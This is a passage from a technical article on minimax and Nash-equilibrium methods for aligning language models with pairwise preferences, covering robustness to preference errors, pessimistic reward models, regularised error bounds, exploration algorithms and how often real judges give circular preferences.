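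| 0.60 (correct) | 0.286, 0.143, 0.571 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.308, 0.077, 0.615 | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.501 | 0.333, 0.002, 0.666 | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.499 | 1, 0, 0 | 60.0% | 60.1% |

The learned probability changes by only 0.002 between the last two rows, but the policy goes from giving response a one third of the time to always giving it. When the learned probability is below 0.5, response a beats both other responses, so it is a Condorcet winner. At exactly 0.5, both policies and every mixture of them are minimax winners.

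The jump in the policy need not lower its win rate much. If the true probability were 0.501 and the learned one 0.499, c would beat "always a" in just 50.1% of comparisons. The bigger loss in the table comes from the larger error of 0.101. So a developer can have good reason to trust the computed policy's win rate even when its particular mix of answers is unreliable.

A KL penalty makes the policy more stable. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, moving the learned preference probability from 0.501 to 0.499 changes each response's probability by at most about 0.003.

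### Preparing for the worst preferences

Ahmed and colleagues call the danger of narrow majorities "fragile consensus". They address it by training a policy that does well under every preference function close to the learned one. In the regularised game, the opponent chooses both a competing policy and the preference function, which can differ from the learned one by at most ρ. They measure this difference by summing the KL divergences between the new and old probabilities for each pair.

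In the running example, reducing c's majority over a from 60% to a tie requires a budget of 0.02. Reducing a's 90% majority over b to a tie requires 0.51, about 25 times as much, so a small budget can erase only the weak preference.

A simpler version of the problem shows the benefit and drawback of such caution. Suppose P(c ≻ a) may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the other two probabilities are certain, and there is no KL penalty. The ordinary minimax winner, (2/7, 1/7, 4/7), could then win as little as 44.3% of its comparisons, whereas the most cautious policy, (1/4, 1/12, 2/3), always wins at least 46.7%. But if the original estimate of 0.6 is right, b beats the cautious policy 53.3% of the time, while no policy beats the ordinary winner more than half the time.

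Computing the exact worst case can be intractable for larger problems, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference function, and a variable that sets the penalty for exceeding the budget. They prove that the average policy converges at a rate of 1/√T to within an error of the best worst-case value, and this error does not shrink with training. Under their assumptions, the error is at least ρ/(4β). One of their experiments uses ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, which makes the error at least 1, the full range of a win rate. An additional assumption removes the error, but they state that their experiments do not verify any of the guarantees.

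That experiment used 60 generated three-response cycles, each with one narrow majority and two large ones. Ordinary training ended about 0.032 below the best worst-case value for ρ = 0.2, and robust training came within 0.0014 of it. But the policies trained for budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the actual budget was 0.05.

They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM supplying the preferences. Across two training budgets, three other language models preferred the robust model's summaries to those of Nash-MD in 49% to 73% of comparisons, with five of the six results above 50%. This suggests that the policy transfers to judges it was not trained on. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of robustness, because the robust method also trained a separate opponent, while Nash-MD used a mixture of the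 policy and its reference as the opponent.

### The worst plausible reward model

Other alignment papers use "minimax" or "maximin" for a different problem, in which the adversary chooses a reward model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a fixed set of comparisons. They look for the policy with the best result in

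max over π, min over r: c · (E[r(y)] − E[r(y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, c is a positive weight, and L(r) is the log-loss on the data. The adversary can give the policy's responses low rewards, but the loss term penalizes rewards that contradict the comparisons.

If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, this problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the baseline responses. The best policy for each r is then the usual exponential one, and substituting its implicit reward turns the term in brackets into the average of −β log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)). Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline responses.

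They illustrate the benefit with a dataset of one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between a and an unseen response c, which may be terrible. The extra term moves all the probability to a. Their theorem guarantees a reward within order 1/√N of that of any policy the N comparisons cover, so the data needn't cover every competing policy.

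*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) repeats a similar calculation as new comparisons arrive. The adversary must choose a reward model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and the policy maximises its improvement over the previous policy under that reward. Keeping the old policy always gives an improvement of zero, so the exact solution is at least as good as the old policy under every reward model the adversary could choose. With Llama 2 7B and GPT-4's judgments, the method averaged 57.1% accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 50.8% for online DPO, but such tests do not measure how hard a policy is to beat.

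#### Why the targets differ

With circular preferences, the cautious policy and the minimax winner differ even when data are unlimited. In the running example with equal numbers of each comparison, only the fitted Bradley–Terry reward remains plausible. Without a KL penalty, the cautious policy therefore always gives response a, whereas the minimax winner mixes all three responses.

They can also differ when a true reward exists. Suppose we know that y₁ beats a baseline response 60% of the time. Our best estimate is that a less familiar response, y₂, beats the baseline 65% of the time, but any rate from 40% to 85% is plausible.

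- The minimax winner of the estimated preferences always gives y₂.
- The policy with the best worst-case reward relative to the baseline always gives y₁.
- The policy with the best worst-case win rate gives y₂ about 60% of the time and y₁ about 40%.

Caution about rewards accounts only for how bad the policy's own response might be. In the robust game, a competitor might give y₂, and y₂ might be the better answer, so always giving y₁ is risky too.

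### When errors count only through their square

A KL penalty can also reduce the loss from errors. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a regularised game, the loss from estimation error is proportional to the square of the error. A simplified version of the argument assumes a KL penalty and a largest error of ε. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the learned game, π̃ its best opponent in the true game, and X the amount by which π̂'s payoff against π̃, including the penalties, falls below 1/2.

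1. In the learned game, π̂ gets at least 1/2 against π̃. The penalties are the same in both games, so X is at most the average error over pairs drawn from π̂ and π̃.
2. Over pairs drawn from π̂ alone, the errors cancel, because swapping two responses changes the error's sign. So X ≤ ε · D, where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities.
3. By switching from π̂ to π̃, the opponent gains β · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃), which is at least βD²/2. This gain is X, so D ≤ √(2X/β).

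Combining the last two steps gives

X ≤ 2ε²/β

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.002, compared with 0.01 from the ordinary bound. Once ε exceeds β/2, this bound is worse than the ordinary one. At β = 0.005, for example, the same error gives a bound of 0.04. The result applies only to the penalised game.

To control errors on pairs that no one has compared, Lee and colleagues assume a *bilinear* preference model:

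P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(φ(x,y)ᵀ Θ φ(x,y'))

Each response has a known list φ of d features, and Θ is an unknown matrix whose entries change sign when one swaps rows and columns, so swapping the responses reverses the result. Two features per response are enough to reproduce the running example exactly, including its cycle. The matrix has only d(d − 1)/2 unknown numbers, however many responses there are, so each comparison provides information about many others.

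Their simplest algorithm draws one response from the equilibrium of the current estimate and another from an exploration policy, then updates the estimate. Over T rounds, the total loss grows at most like (log T)²/β or √T, whichever is smaller, ignoring further logarithmic factors and the effect of the features. The proof assumes that the exploration policy's features vary in every direction, which rules out a response like d whose distinguishing feature never appears in the data. The bound also grows steeply with the number of features. Even with ten well-spread features and all constants ignored, the guarantee is uninformative until about 100 million comparisons. The experiments are preliminary simulations.

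*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exploration assumption by drawing the second response from the reference policy. The regularised equilibrium is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference to give any particular response, so the reference always provides some coverage. But the paper's bound also includes this factor, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

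### Comparisons that on-policy sampling misses

An exponential factor like this can reflect a real difficulty. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which INPO needs a number of samples exponential in 1/β before it makes useful progress. At β = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the gap stays above a fixed constant for the first 1.8 billion samples. The cause is the coverage problem seen with REBEL, where on-policy sampling almost never produces the response that would beat the policy.

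ENPO adds an *explorer*, a second policy that supplies one response in each training pair. The algorithm chooses the explorer by looking for responses on which the current policy could still differ greatly from some alternative that fits the earlier data. The main policy learns by regression on log-ratios, as in REBEL, with an extra term that keeps it close to its recent behaviour. The total gap over T rounds then grows roughly as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/β.

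The theorem assumes that a finite set of policies contains nearly every exact update. It also requires many judgments because each round estimates the win rates of all stored responses against the latest policy. By round 100, there are about 10,000 stored responses with 100 comparisons each, which takes about a million judgments for that round alone.

For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the search for an explorer with a cheaper approximation, called DENPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and repeated every run three times. The table shows average scores in per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge:

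| KL weight on each update, 1/η | INPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.00375 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.001875 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.0009375 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

The starting model scored 28.6% and 36.4%. DENPO has no advantage at the largest KL weight, but it tolerates much larger steps than INPO. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by about two points on AlpacaEval and four on Arena-Hard. The experiment changed both the explorer and the stabilising term, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from exploration. It also doesn't test circular preferences, because the feedback came from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a scalar reward model.

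### Rankings and cycles in one model

An error in the form of the preference model can also distort the game. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a bilinear model with a fixed number of features can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference to the bilinear term:

log-odds that y beats y' = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

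The reward represents the overall ranking, and the second term represents cycles. If we split the running example's log-odds in this way, with equal weight on each response, the rewards are 0.60 for a, −0.15 for c and −0.45 for b. The second term adds 1.15 to the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a.

Their training method, DSPPO, uses SPPO's update but changes the preference model as training proceeds. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. They prove that the gap of the average policy still falls like 1/√T, because the changes to the preferences shrink quickly enough. The theorem assumes the final learned model is correct, so it doesn't account for errors in that model.

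The schedule also matters for short runs. The main experiments used λ = 1 and three rounds, so the weight on the cyclic part was zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. In the running example, response a would beat the other two in all three rounds, and the cycle would not return until round 22.

Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid model on artificial cycles of three responses, plus a fourth that beat all three, built from UltraFeedback's ratings of several qualities. The hybrid model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than the purely bilinear model. Its gains were small on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the better bilinear model.

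With a hybrid preference model based on Gemma-2B, DSPPO reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval, 1.75 points above SPPO with the same preference model. This gain may come from the stronger weight on the ranking. It is not evidence that modelling cycles helps, because the schedule gives the cyclic part less than half its normal weight throughout.

### Cycles in real judgments

Of these newer methods, only robust Nash alignment came with a measurement of cycles on real model outputs. Ahmed and colleagues found that PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in 1.4% of triples. The closest Bradley–Terry model differed from PairRM's probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. By the ε-bound, errors of that size would do little harm if they were uniform, but an average can hide larger errors on particular pairs.

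Other judges produce more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Choosing every winner by coin flip would give 25%.

Random mistakes could produce these rates even if the judges don't hold stable circular preferences. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking but gets each verdict wrong independently with probability f. Three verdicts then form a cycle with probability f(1 − f), so error rates of about 5% and 19% would account for the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. A judge that switches between several consistent rankings, as in the models Chawla and colleagues studied, can also produce cycles. Repeating each comparison many times would help separate random mistakes from lasting cycles. The same test with human annotators would show how often the minimax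 winner differs from the response with the highest reward.
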